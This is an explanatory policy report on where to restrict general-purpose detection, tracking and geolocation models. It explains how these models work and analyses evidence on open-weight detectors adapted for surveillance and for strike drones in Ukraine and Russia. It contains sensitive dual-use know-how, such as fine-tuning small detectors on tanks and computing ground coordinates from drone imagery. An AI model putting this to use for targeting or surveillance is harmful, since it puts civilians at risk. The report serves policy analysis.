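# Where to Restrict General-Purpose Detection, Tracking and Geolocation Models

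## What perception models do and where a restriction can be placed

A perception model is a machine-learning model that identifies what is in images or video and where it is. Such models find defects on production lines and tumours in medical scans, and they warn drivers about people in the road. They also help police search camera footage and help weapons home in on vehicles. Most of this work is detection, tracking or geolocation. Detection marks each object of a given kind in an image. Tracking follows an object through a video or from one camera to another. Geolocation works out where a picture was taken, or the ground coordinates of something visible in it.

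People who want to limit harmful uses disagree about what to restrict. Some would restrict the general model, which thousands of products may share. Others would restrict the finished product, its export, or the people who operate it. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the models produce and how a company or an army builds a product around one.

### Detection

A detector takes an image and returns a list of entries, each with a box (four numbers that fix its corners), a label such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in between in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. The network can propose thousands of boxes for one image, many of them on the same object. A clean-up step keeps only the most confident box in each overlapping group, and a threshold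 then removes the boxes with low scores. Zouzou and colleagues warn that the confidence score, though it looks like a probability, often overstates or understates the real uncertainty. The product's developer picks the threshold, and a lower one detects more people but raises more false alarms.

The standard score for detectors is mAP@0.5, or mean average precision at an overlap of 0.5. Overlap is the area the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the prediction is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000. The overlap is 0.67, so the prediction counts as correct. At 40 pixels, the overlap falls to 0.43 and the prediction counts as a false alarm.

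Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of the four pedestrians found so far. After two boxes, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. After four boxes, both are 0.75, and recall rises no further because the detector misses the last pedestrian. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, with temporary dips in precision smoothed out by convention. Here that is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. If the same detector scores 0.51 on bicycles, its mAP@0.5 over the two classes is 0.60.

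A good mAP does not guarantee that a detector will perform well at the threshold its operator uses. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) set the threshold for YOLO11n, a small detector from Ultralytics, using aerial photos of one mountain location. When they tested it at new locations, its false alarm rate was 1.7 to 3.4 times the intended rate.

### Tracking

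A tracker takes in video and adds an identity to each box, so that "person 7" in one frame is still person 7 a second later. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop in Meta's model of the same name. On every frame, the tracker predicts each known object's new position from its last one, while the detector separately lists everything that fits the request. A matching step pairs the two lists by overlap and gives a new identity to any detection left over. Crowds and obstructions cause most of the problems, so the system suppresses tracks that detections have stopped confirming and periodically replaces the tracker's prediction with a fresh, confident detection.

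*SAM 3* is also an open-vocabulary model. The user types a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", and the model outlines and follows every match without retraining. Following a person from one camera to the next also requires software to match people by appearance, because the two views share no frame-to-frame overlap.

### Geolocation

"Geolocation" refers to two different operations. The first, photo geolocation, estimates where a picture was taken. Some methods divide the globe into cells and pick one, while others copy the coordinates of the most similar image in a database. General vision-language models, which accept pictures and text and answer in text, can also do this.

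Older rankings put the specialised methods ahead, but Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where or Who?* that this was partly because the methods could recognise the photographer instead of the place. In four of the five benchmarks they audited, between 56% and 98% of the test images came from photographers whose other pictures were in the data that the specialised methods train on or search. When they removed this overlap, PLONK, the former leader on a street-view benchmark, fell from 73.6% to 46.9% at naming the right country. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol 57.9%. On photos from Flickr, Gemini placed 24.3% within one kilometre. The best photo locators in this comparison are therefore general-purpose models, and a restriction on only the purpose-built ones would not cover them.

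Pixel-to-ground geolocation starts from an object that a detector has already found. Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations*, set out the procedure for a drone that has spotted a person:

1. Find the person's position in the frame, in pixels.
2. Look up the drone's position and tilt at the moment of capture.
3. Do the same for the gimbal, the stabilised mount that holds the camera.
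4. Compute where the camera was and which way it pointed.
5. Cast a ray from the camera through the person until it meets a terrain map.
6. Read off latitude, longitude and altitude at that point.
7. Report the coordinates and show the uncertainty on a map.

Only step 1 needs a perception model. The other steps use geometry, satellite positioning and, in this case, public elevation data from the US Geological Survey. When the team aimed the camera at a known point, the horizontal error averaged about 1.5 metres and peaked near 4.2. When a detector supplied the pixel, some errors passed 10 metres, largely because the drone's altitude reading did not match the terrain map and its satellite fix was poor. *PiLoT* (2026) uses the same ray casting but estimates the drone's position and orientation by matching the camera image to a 3D model of the area.

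### Pretraining, open weights and fine-tuning

Developers usually pretrain a detector on a large, general collection of images before training it for a particular product. The usual collection is COCO, a set of everyday photographs with labelled objects. COCO has only 118,000 training images, so developers commonly pretrain on the larger Objects365 first, as *DINOv3* (2025) notes. People and cars are among the standard categories, so a general detector can already find them before anyone has chosen a use for it.

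A model's weights are the millions of numbers, set during training, that determine its output. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* calls a model open-weight when people can download its weights and run them on their own machines. Users can then also alter the weights. Visitors to the download page for Meta's *SAM 3.1*, an update of *SAM 3*, get the files after agreeing to share contact information. The page shows 79,176 downloads in a month and lists 12 fine-tuned versions by other people. A developer cannot recall weights after release, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out.

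Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, to fit it to a new task. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) reports that before fine-tuning, GroundingDINO, an open-vocabulary detector, scored 49.2 out of 100 on a benchmark of fairly common objects but 16 on a collection of 100 specialised datasets. (These scores average over stricter overlaps than 0.5 as well, so they run lower than mAP@0.5.) *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) reports results for detectors fine-tuned on the same 100 datasets, which average about 1,640 images each. GroundingDINO reached 62.3, and a YOLO11 model with only 2.6 million weights reached 55.5.

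### Seven layers and who controls them

A finished product has seven layers. The sensor and its imagery form the bottom layer, which the camera's owner controls. A law can restrict where the owner points the camera or how long they keep the footage.

The next place to restrict is the training data, whose collector decides who gets it. Ukraine's defence ministry lets vetted developers train on selected parts of its labelled combat footage inside a protected environment, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews. One level above the data, manufacturers and the governments that regulate their exports control the chips. CSIS lists China's ban on selling key drone parts and microelectronics to Ukraine among the forces that shaped the Ukrainian industry.

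The general model belongs to its developer, who can keep the weights private or release them under a licence. Whoever did the extra training holds the fine-tuned model. A restriction at this layer can be as simple as encryption. Ukrainian firms, for example, encrypt the software on their drones so that an enemy who captures one cannot easily copy it.

The integrator combines the model with sensors, software and hardware into a working system, and can fix in code what a detection is allowed to trigger. Permits and licences apply to the operator, the person or body that uses the result. For example, Russell Bernal and colleagues wanted to test on a steep hill in an Indiana park but had no authorisation to fly there, so they ran that site's tests from the ground.

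Policy writers usually reduce all this to two terms. A model-level restriction limits the general model itself: its training, its weights, its licence, or who may obtain it. A system-level restriction limits the product built from the model, or the sale or use of that product. Chips and cameras fall under neither term, and a fine-tuned model is a borderline case because it is still a file of weights but somebody made it for a particular purpose.

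Restrictions also come in three forms, which differ in who has to enforce them. A technical limit is built into the restricted item itself, as encryption is. It works without anyone's cooperation, but someone with access and skill can remove it, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights has that access.

Enforcing a contract term depends on the rights holder noticing a breach and acting on it. Ultralytics releases its detectors under AGPL-3.0, an open-source licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its source code on the same terms. Venkat and Anjali note the licence and leave the detector out of their own release.

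A legal duty applies whether or not anyone agreed to it, but a state can enforce it only within its jurisdiction. The pilot who shot Venkat and Anjali's field footage held a remote pilot certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

All three forms of restriction can apply to a single layer. A developer can withhold a general model's weights or release them with terms that limit their use, and a government can require a licence to export them.

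### One person detector in three products

Suppose three teams start from a pretrained YOLO model, one of a family of small, fast detectors, and "person" is already among its categories.

In *No Pedestrian Left Behind*, Aly and ElAarag (2026) fine-tuned YOLOv12 for a road-crossing camera using pictures of children, elderly people and people with disabilities, and reached an mAP@0.5 of 0.756. They added an off-the-shelf tracker and a signal controller that adds three seconds, at most twice, if a vulnerable pedestrian is on the crossing with less than four seconds left. In 10,000 simulated crossings, the share of people still in the road when the signal changed fell from 9.10% to 2.60%. The simulation allowed for missed detections, but nobody has yet shown the benefit on a real street.

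For a rescue drone, Venkat and Anjali retrained YOLO11n to detect only people, using aerial photos from mountain search exercises. At new locations it found about 45% of the people, and about 54% when a larger model on the ground re-scored the 16 most promising image crops from each frame. Results were worse in their own field footage, where a detector's 16 best candidates included a motionless person in earth-toned clothes in at most 7.5% of the samples. Detection was worse still in the dark. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) reports that detectors found 2 of 759 people in 300 real night-time drone images.

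The last team builds a strike drone. According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers draw on open-source vision software and existing models, and train small models on small datasets to run on cheap onboard chips. The study's examples of target recognition are mostly vehicles and other equipment, so the use of a person detector in this role is partly supposition. The airframe need not be specialized either, since the same small quadcopter can serve as a scout, a radio relay, a bomber or a one-way attack drone, depending on what a unit attaches to it.

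| Layer | Road-crossing camera | Rescue drone | Strike drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and imagery | Fixed camera over the road | Downward-looking drone camera | Drone camera closing on a target |
| Training data | Public street photos | Public search-exercise photos | Combat footage and social media images |
| Chip | Small computer at the roadside | Small onboard computer | Small onboard module |
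| General model | Pretrained YOLO | The same | The same, by supposition |
| Fine-tuned model | Three kinds of vulnerable pedestrian | One class, "person" | Military targets |
| Integrated system | Tracker and signal timer | Geolocation and a map | Tracker, steering and explosive |
| Operator | City traffic department | Search team with a certified pilot | Soldiers |

Only the general model is identical across the three products, though they use the same kind of chips. Their outputs also take the same form, a box with a label and a score, which is roughly what people mean when they call such a model capability-neutral. All the differences between the products come from other layers.

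Detectors trained on ground-level photos lose accuracy on aerial images. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports drops of 50% and 30% for two well-known models. A crossing detector would therefore be a poor starting point for either drone, while the two drones need similar training images and similar geometry.

They can even divide the work in the same way. In one of Russell Bernal and colleagues' tests, a drone detected a person and sent the coordinates to a second drone, which turned to face the spot. CSIS describes scout drones in Ukraine that locate targets and pass precise positions to heavier strike drones.

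CSIS found that Ukrainian operators still make the decision to attack, and a rescue team chooses whether to act on a reported position. Only the traffic signal, the least dangerous of the three, responds to a detection without a human decision, and its worst false alarm delays drivers by six seconds.

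## What "capability-neutral" means and where it stops being true

Garcia and Katirai (2026) complain in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* that computer-vision researchers tend to present their field as neutral and purely technical. "Neutral" can mean three things here, and people often defend one of them with evidence for another.

1. Same operation: the model does the same computation in harmless and harmful uses.
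2. Indistinguishable outputs: someone who sees only the outputs cannot tell which use they serve.
3. Balanced uses: in practice, people put the model to good uses about as often as to bad ones.

A model is capability-neutral between two uses when it performs the same operation in both and its outputs are indistinguishable. A model can therefore be neutral between one pair of uses and not another. Neutrality doesn't mean that people use the model equally often for both uses in a pair, which only a count of actual uses could establish.

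A little probability shows why the claims come apart. Suppose someone sees one output and wants to know whether it came from a harmful use. Bayes' rule gives:

odds of harm after seeing the output = odds of harm before × (how often harmful uses produce that output ÷ how often harmless uses do)

If outputs are indistinguishable, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds of harm do not change. Suppose a person detector has 100 customers, of whom 90 follow political opponents and 10 time traffic lights. A box labelled "person" with a score of 0.87 leaves the odds of harm at 9 to 1. The detector is capability-neutral even though 90 of its 100 customers use it for harm.

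In practice, a model's outputs reveal a little about how it is being used. Many tiny bounding boxes suggest a camera high above the ground, for example, but they do not show whether the camera is on a rescue drone or a scout drone looking for soldiers.

### Counting the uses

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues tried to measure how far computer-vision research feeds surveillance. They collected more than 19,000 papers from the 1990 to 2020 proceedings of CVPR, the field's leading conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

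Six researchers read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents and recorded the most specific kind of human data each one dealt with. 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. Most of these concerned bodies or body parts such as faces (71% of papers and 65% of patents). Another 18% of papers and 16% of patents concerned places people occupy, such as homes, offices and roads, and included a paper on picking out the objects in an office. Without this group, the totals fall to 72% and 70%. In each set, 1% dealt purely with non-human things, and the rest were too vague to classify.

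In the full collection, the team counted a patent as a surveillance patent if its text contained any word from a list. The list includes "surveillance", "military" and "prisoner", but also "face", "hand", "man", "office", "street", "pedestrian" and "friend". The researchers checked each candidate word by reading ten patents that contained it, and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory.

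By this measure, surveillance patents cited 50% of the 664 patent-cited papers from the 1990s and 79% of the 2,327 from the 2010s. That is a rise from about 330 papers to about 1,840, more than fivefold. Most of the rise comes from growth in the field and its patenting. The number of papers that any patent cited grew by a factor of 3.5, while the share linked to surveillance grew by a factor of about 1.6.

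A patent citation shows that somebody, usually the applicant or a patent examiner, listed the paper as relevant earlier work. It does not establish that the invention depends on the paper, that anyone built the invention, or that a police force uses it. When the team checked the citation links, over 99% were correct, though the method finds only 78% of the citations that exist.

The word search would also count a patent on Aly and ElAarag's road-crossing controller as surveillance, because the patent would almost certainly contain "pedestrian" and "street". It misses patents that use "object" to mean a person, and no patent search can find a system that nobody patented.

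Kalluri and colleagues would not agree that counting the crossing controller was a mistake. They define surveillance, at its most general, as gathering or attending to data that someone can connect to other people. They also hold, following a long tradition in surveillance studies, that the possibility of monitoring is enough to cause fear and self-censorship. None of the 200 documents they read described a system that guaranteed people control over their own data.

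They add that the field's language obscures how much of its work is about people. One paper on classifying "objects" never mentions humans in its text, but its first figure lists "person" and "person sitting" among the objects, in three-point type. "You're literally objectifying people," co-author Myra Cheng told 404 Media, in *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. The team concludes that computer vision is a foundation for surveillance and that small changes to its applications will not be enough. Jathan Sadowski agreed in a commentary for *Nature*, describing "an intimate relationship between academic research and surveillance applications", according to Nature Asia's press release (2025).

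The strongest reply is that the definition is too broad. Castro (2023) makes this argument in *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology* against privacy campaigners rather than this study, but it applies here too. Castro objects that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) defines surveillance technology so broadly that nearly every digital device qualifies, including televisions. Calling binoculars a surveillance technology is misleading because sports fans and birdwatchers use them too, whereas the primary purpose of wiretaps is surveillance. A search for words like "hand" and "street" cannot tell whether surveillance is a technology's primary purpose.

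This seems right about the fivefold figure, which measures how much patented computer vision concerns people, not how much harm it does. But Castro's conclusion that surveillance is not AI's primary purpose rests on examples from all of AI, including drug discovery and weather-based farming. That conclusion is harder to defend for computer vision, since about seven in ten of the hand-read papers concerned human bodies or body parts.

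Garcia and Katirai used a stricter test. They looked for documented military or surveillance work by each of the 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored the three main computer-vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found it for 44%, and about 30% of those did not publicly disclose it. They also defined surveillance more narrowly than Kalluri and colleagues did, as involving potential or actual harm, coercion or control. However, they counted whole companies, so a conglomerate with one defence product adds as much to the 44% as a firm that makes only defence products.

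Together, the two studies make it hard to believe that watching people is a marginal use of computer vision. Neither counts deployments or sorts them into good and bad, and any claim that the good and bad uses roughly balance is a guess.

### Six models

We can check whether two uses involve the same operation and produce indistinguishable outputs for each model. The table lists one harmless use of each model and one that a restriction might target.

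| Model | What it returns | Harmless use | Use a restriction might aim at | What ends neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector | Boxes labelled "person" | Timing a crossing signal | Steering a weapon | User |
| Detector fine-tuned on armoured vehicles | Boxes labelled "armoured vehicle" | Monitoring a ceasefire | Guiding a strike | Labels and data |
| Cross-camera person matching | Sightings of the same person | Finding a lost child | Following a dissident | Task |
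| Face recognition | Similarity between two faces | Unlocking a phone | Naming protesters | Task, then the user's data |
| Ethnicity classifier | An ethnic category for a face | Checking a dataset's balance | Flagging a minority to police | Labels |
| Photo-geolocation model | A place or coordinates | Verifying a news photo | Finding someone in hiding | User |

The person detector passes both tests, and it stops being neutral only when someone connects it to a traffic signal or a steering system.

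Fine-tuning a model on armoured vehicles doesn't change the kind of computation it performs, but the developer has chosen images and a label that are needed far more often in military uses than in civilian ones. The label "armoured vehicle" therefore raises the odds of a military use. It doesn't settle whether the use is harmful, since a ceasefire monitor would want the same detector. Garcia and Katirai describe a similar ambiguity in humanitarian demining, where military organisations fund projects that meet a community's needs but that armed forces could repurpose.

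A cross-camera matcher turns each picture of a person into a list of numbers, and training pushes pictures of the same person towards similar lists. The matcher is neutral between finding a lost child and following a dissident, but not about whether a particular person is followed at all, because its whole task is to link one individual's appearances. The field calls this "reidentification", which is on Kalluri and colleagues' word list, and here the keyword looks fair.

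Face recognition works in much the same way, except that a face can still identify someone who has changed clothes. The same weights can unlock a phone, by comparing the face at the camera with one stored face whose owner agreed to it, or name a protester, by comparing a face with a gallery of thousands. The gallery, which the operator supplies, makes most of the difference. Mistakes in the second use are serious. Kalluri and colleagues cite at least four wrongful arrests in the United States after police used face recognition, all of Black men.

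The ethnicity classifier runs the same kind of computation as a dog-breed classifier, but its labels mean that every system built on it sorts people by ethnicity, whoever uses it. Auditing a dataset is a legitimate reason to do this, though it is hard to think of many others.

A photo geolocation model gives a journalist and a stalker the same coordinates, and the harm depends on whose photo it is and whether that person wanted to be found. General vision-language models now match or beat most specialised locators, so there may be no separate geolocation model to examine.

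This affects where a restriction can go. An inspector with only a model's weights and documentation could recognise the armoured-vehicle detector, the ethnicity classifier and the two matching models, but would learn nothing useful from the person detector or the photo locator, because what makes them harmful is outside those files.

### Open-vocabulary models

An open-vocabulary detector takes the labels out of the file as well. With Meta's *SAM 3*, the user supplies them by typing a phrase.

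Carion and colleagues describe how the model finds every object that matches a phrase. One network encodes the image and another encodes the phrase. Both learned from 5.4 billion image-text pairs, so a phrase and a picture of the thing it names have similar codes. A third network then adjusts the image's code based on the phrase.

Next, each of 200 "object queries" produces a box around one possible match and a score for how well that object fits the phrase. A "presence token" estimates the chance that the thing appears anywhere in the image, and the model multiplies each query's score by that estimate. If a query scores 0.8 and presence is 0.9, the result is 0.72, which clears the usual cut-off of 0.5. If the phrase is "yellow school bus" and the image almost certainly has no bus, presence might be 0.1, and even a query that scores 0.95 ends up below 0.1. The model then outlines each remaining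 object.

A user can also draw a box around one example, with or without typing. The model then looks for everything in the image that resembles that example.

The model handles this range of phrases because it was trained on 4 million distinct phrases with high-quality outlines, plus a larger synthetic set. Much of the work went into "hard negatives", which are phrases for things that an earlier version of the model wrongly found in an image. In one smaller test run, adding 30 of these per image raised the main score from 28.3 to 43.0.

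That main score is 100 times the product of how well the outlines match when the object is present and how reliably the model recognises that it is present. On the team's own benchmark, *SAM 3* got 0.66 and 0.82, for a score of 54.1. Human annotators got 72.8, and the best rival model got 24.6.

A rule could leave general models alone and apply only when someone fine-tunes one on military targets. With an ordinary detector, the rule could cover the dataset of tanks, the training run, and the new file of weights with "tank" among its labels. A *SAM 3* user can type "tank" instead, using the same weights as a biologist. The rule would not apply, and the only trace of the new purpose would be that word in the user's own software.

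Nor did the developers keep such subjects out. To find training images on a wide range of topics, Carion and colleagues built a catalogue of concepts from Wikidata, and 10,200 of its entries are military equipment, against 1,100 for medical equipment. (This is a count of catalogue entries, not of training images.)

The developers trained the model to find nothing when a user types a slur or a judgement such as "a smart person". In the model card, they ask users to use their best judgement and refer them to the SAM License for restrictions. Blocking words does not separate harmful uses from legitimate ones, since a rescue team and a stalker may both type "person in red jacket".

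The ACLU, which Castro criticises, expects this kind of model to spread quickly. It predicts on its site that many kinds of security companies will build such models into their products, and that people may increasingly run them locally rather than through a large AI company's servers.

Prompting with a typed phrase does not yet make fine-tuning irrelevant. On the 100 specialised datasets that Robicheaux and colleagues collected, *SAM 3* scores 15.2 from typed labels alone and 36.5 after fine-tuning on ten examples per class. The tiny YOLO11 model reached 55.5 after full fine-tuning, although *SAM 3* is far larger, with roughly 850 million weights. Carion and colleagues name aircraft types and thermal imagery among *SAM 3*'s weak points, and both matter a good deal to an army.

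General-purpose models are also weak on images taken from above. Dabaja and Celik (2026), in *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, ran *SAM 3* without fine-tuning on DIOR, a set of satellite and aerial images with 20 kinds of object. Given only typed names, it reached an mAP@0.5 of only 0.168, though that beat four other families of open-vocabulary model. Drawing a box around one example raised accuracy sharply, but the researchers took each box from the correct labels for the same image, so in effect somebody had already found the first target.

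Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five older models on 3,592 aerial images. The best model had a false-positive rate of 69%. The main problem was confusing one category with another, and scores improved greatly when the list of possible categories shrank from 80 to about three. An operator looking for one kind of vehicle needs only a short list, so the 80-category result may understate how well the models would work for that operator.

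Other work suggests that models using phrases can recognize objects outside their training labels, though only vaguely. The system in *DroneGround* (2026) describes what a drone is carrying. Its developers left every gun category out of the final fine-tuning, then tested it on drones carrying guns. A YOLO detector with fixed labels failed on these drones, while *DroneGround* often gave answers such as "drone carrying a payload", which is a useful warning but does not identify a gun.

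A rule triggered by fine-tuning would also restrict people who have nothing to do with targeting, because much fine-tuning only adapts a model to a new camera angle. One open-vocabulary detector's score on drone photos rose from 8.59 to 12.2 after extra training on drone images, according to *Light-Weight Cross-Modal Enhancement Method with Benchmark Construction for UAV-based Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2025). Rescue teams need that kind of training as much as armies do, and Venkat and Anjali did it for their mountain searches. A rule based on target labels in the training data would exempt them, but it would still miss a user who types the target's name as a prompt.

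Even the training data may stop being a reliable sign that a model has been specialised. Carion and colleagues held all food and drink concepts out of training, then had *SAM 3* outline food in new images and had other AI models check the outlines. They fine-tuned the model on these labels, mixed with general data. With enough machine-made labels, it did about as well as a model fine-tuned on human-made ones. The experiment covered only food, but nothing in the method is specific to food. An integrator who did the same with vehicles would have a specialised detector without anyone labelling a vehicle by hand.

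## Open-weight detectors adapted for targeting and surveillance

Restricting general models can only prevent harms that depend on them. The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of how much harms depend on these models, because both armies build cheap drones around commercial electronics and Ukrainian specialists take apart the Russian drones they recover.

The evidence comes in three grades. In documented cases, a published paper or code identifies the general-purpose model. Reported cases rest on descriptions of the software by journalists, analysts or officials who conducted interviews or examined wreckage. Inferred cases rest only on what a system does or how such systems are usually built.

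Measuring how much a general model contributes to an adapted detector requires comparing the detector with the system its builders would have made without that model, either by training from scratch or by downloading a different one. Developers rarely run that comparison, so any estimate of the contribution involves some guesswork. The detector's score before fine-tuning is not a substitute, because the pretrained weights also make fine-tuning easier.

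### Fine-tuning a small detector on military vehicles

The clearest documented case is Solovei (2025), *Training YOLO Models for Real-Time Object Detection on UAV*, a bachelor's thesis from Kyiv-Mohyla Academy. Solovei started from the smallest version of YOLOv8, pretrained on COCO. Solovei then merged public datasets of tanks, armoured vehicles and personnel carriers, removed poor images, and added pictures of civilians and civilian vehicles to address ethical concerns. On this collection, fine-tuning raised the detector's mAP@0.5 from 0.305 to 0.736. Its mAP averaged over overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95, a stricter measure, rose from 0.169 to 0.512.

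Much of the gap probably comes from missing labels. COCO has categories for people, cars and trucks but none for tanks, and mAP averages over classes. A detector that scored 0.76 on two classes it had labels for and zero on three it didn't would average about 0.30. The general model may well have put boxes around the tanks and labeled them as trucks.

On this reading, the military part of the capability came from fine-tuning on labelled pictures that were already public. Determining how much the pretrained weights contributed would require a third score, from the same network trained from scratch on the same pictures.

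The score of 0.736 also doesn't predict performance at the front. Solovei also tried the detector on combat video from first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer by watching the drone's camera feed, but the score comes from the merged dataset. Venkat and Anjali's rescue detector raised far more false alarms than intended when it was used in new mountains, and conditions change faster on a battlefield than in the mountains.

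The choice of general detector also matters little. In *Exploring Neural Network Methods for Software of Military Object Detection*, Bychkov, Merkulova and colleagues trained three general designs to find military objects in drone video. On 250 test images, YOLO found 96.2% of the objects, Faster R-CNN 94.7% and SSD 90.9%. Faster R-CNN drew the most accurate boxes, but YOLO was nearly three times as fast, and the team preferred it partly for its speed.

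Their main measure is the share of real objects that the detector found, so it ignores false alarms. A detector that drew boxes over everything would score well, and the figures are not comparable with Solovei's. The three designs can still be usefully compared with each other. All of them date from 2015 or 2016, and a developer who lost access to one could switch to another and lose a few percentage points. The marginal risk of releasing any single detector, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already allow, is therefore small. This argument does not show that open detectors as a whole add little risk, but they are already public.

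### Strike success in Ukraine and what produced it

The main source on fielded systems, as opposed to student projects, is CSIS's March 2025 study of Ukraine. The study attributes engineers' reliance on open-source vision software to cost, since a drone that flies once has to be cheap and a low price matters more than a tailored design.

In one of the study's examples, the Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a small add-on module for strike drones. Its recognition model was trained on publicly available data and distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, vans and trucks as well as tanks and artillery. CSIS does not name the model, so the use of open weights is an inference.

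The study reports a rise in strike success from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, which CSIS credits to autonomous navigation rather than target recognition. A human pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target and confirms it. Software then takes over for the final approach, where jamming is worst and pilots make most of their mistakes. The software tracks an object that a person has already chosen, so it does not need a label for the object. The improvement therefore does not depend on an open-weight detector.

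The size of the rise is also uncertain. CSIS says the software makes strikes "three to four times more likely to succeed", but its own ranges imply a factor of 3.5 to 8. Operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30–50%. Compared with those pilots, the software raises the success rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7.

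Success here means landing within a reasonable distance of the target, which may not destroy it, and some of the people who supplied the numbers sell the software. An improvement is believable because removing the radio link removes an obvious cause of failure, but the 70–80% figure is not reliable enough to treat as a measured result.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army was using AI drones at scale as of early June 2025. Combat footage published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone lock onto an armoured vehicle and then swerve into a pile of debris. In May 2025, after almost two years of testing, a Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw". The same manufacturer said that cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away, whereas CSIS gives an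 average of one kilometre in combat. The two sources may be describing different cameras and products.

Both armies meanwhile turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Commanders wanted drones that kept working under jamming, and these do because they need no radio link. They need no machine vision either, and the technique, which is decades old, was ready sooner than AI-based alternatives.

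These two sources are not fully independent, because the institute cites the CSIS study and takes one of its main judgements from an expert at CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center. That expert said Ukraine's AI comes from the commercial sector and open source and is reaching its "glass ceilings", so further progress depends on investment. If that is right, open models gave Ukrainian firms a cheap start, but the firms now lack money, computing power and specialists.

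Procurement figures fit the cautious view for 2024. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, out of nearly two million, or about 0.5%.

By 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, machine vision for the final approach was in use at scale and both sides were testing drones that pick their own targets. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. The institute's caution about scale therefore no longer holds for tracking. It still held for target selection through the summer of 2026, when the systems in use were experimental, though they had already killed people.

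The strongest statement about open models comes from the Chinese trade newspaper China Aviation News. Its article *开源软件+商用硬件，成就俄乌战场“AI无人机”* (2026), whose title credits the war's AI drones to open-source software and commercial hardware, says that the Russian and Ukrainian armies both rely mainly on YOLO-type detectors to find and lock onto targets. It cites no evidence for this. The claim is plausible and agrees with what CSIS heard in Ukraine, but it adds little independent support.

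### Russian drones with and without a detector

CSIS's 2026 study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes several Russian drones that work without any detector, which allows a sharper comparison. The study draws on Russian documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

The Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, began as a volunteers' garage project. In the mass-produced version, an operator locks onto a target and the onboard software follows a moving patch that stands out from its background. The software does not classify what it follows, so a ban on all open-weight detectors would not have changed this system. Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the far more expensive Lancets.

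According to CSIS, the V2U, a small attack and reconnaissance drone, reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, an open-weight detector that Ultralytics released in 2020. The V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 carried a mobile-phone modem. Those recovered in October and November carried no communication equipment, so no operator could have chosen their targets in flight.

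Accounts of how the V2U recognises objects differ. CSIS writes that it identifies vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion instead of by semantic classification. The Institute for the Study of War, describing what appears to be the same drone, reports that it does classify targets. YOLO assigns a class to every object it detects, so CSIS's description cannot be right if the drone uses YOLOv5 in the ordinary way. The drone's use of YOLOv5 has been reported but not documented, and nobody has published the drone's model weights.

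If the report is correct, a general model may have contributed more to the V2U than to any other weapon described here, because general detectors already find people and cars, though poorly from the air. They need extra labeled examples to find tanks, so a weapon that attacks any person or vehicle takes less added work than one that attacks only military equipment.

CSIS relays a report that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked.

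Adding labels solves only part of this problem. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that armoured vehicles and howitzers are easy to recognise because they look distinctive. But soldiers on both sides travel to and from the front largely in civilian vehicles, which a drone would have trouble identifying as military unless it saw people in uniform get in. No detector, general or fine-tuned, can tell from a car's appearance whether it is being used by the military. A rule against fine-tuning on military objects would restrict work that makes targeting more selective, but would not restrict weapons that treat every car as a target.

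The deadliest documented failure so far occurred on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, aged 19, 41 and 48. Its target was not a person or a vehicle. The drone had no antenna. On its unencrypted computer, Ukrainian experts found terrain images and code listing the kinds of object it was trained to attack.

The drone had reportedly been set to look for propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that operators had directed it at the petrol station, and that it failed to get around a building and blew up before reaching a tank. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians.

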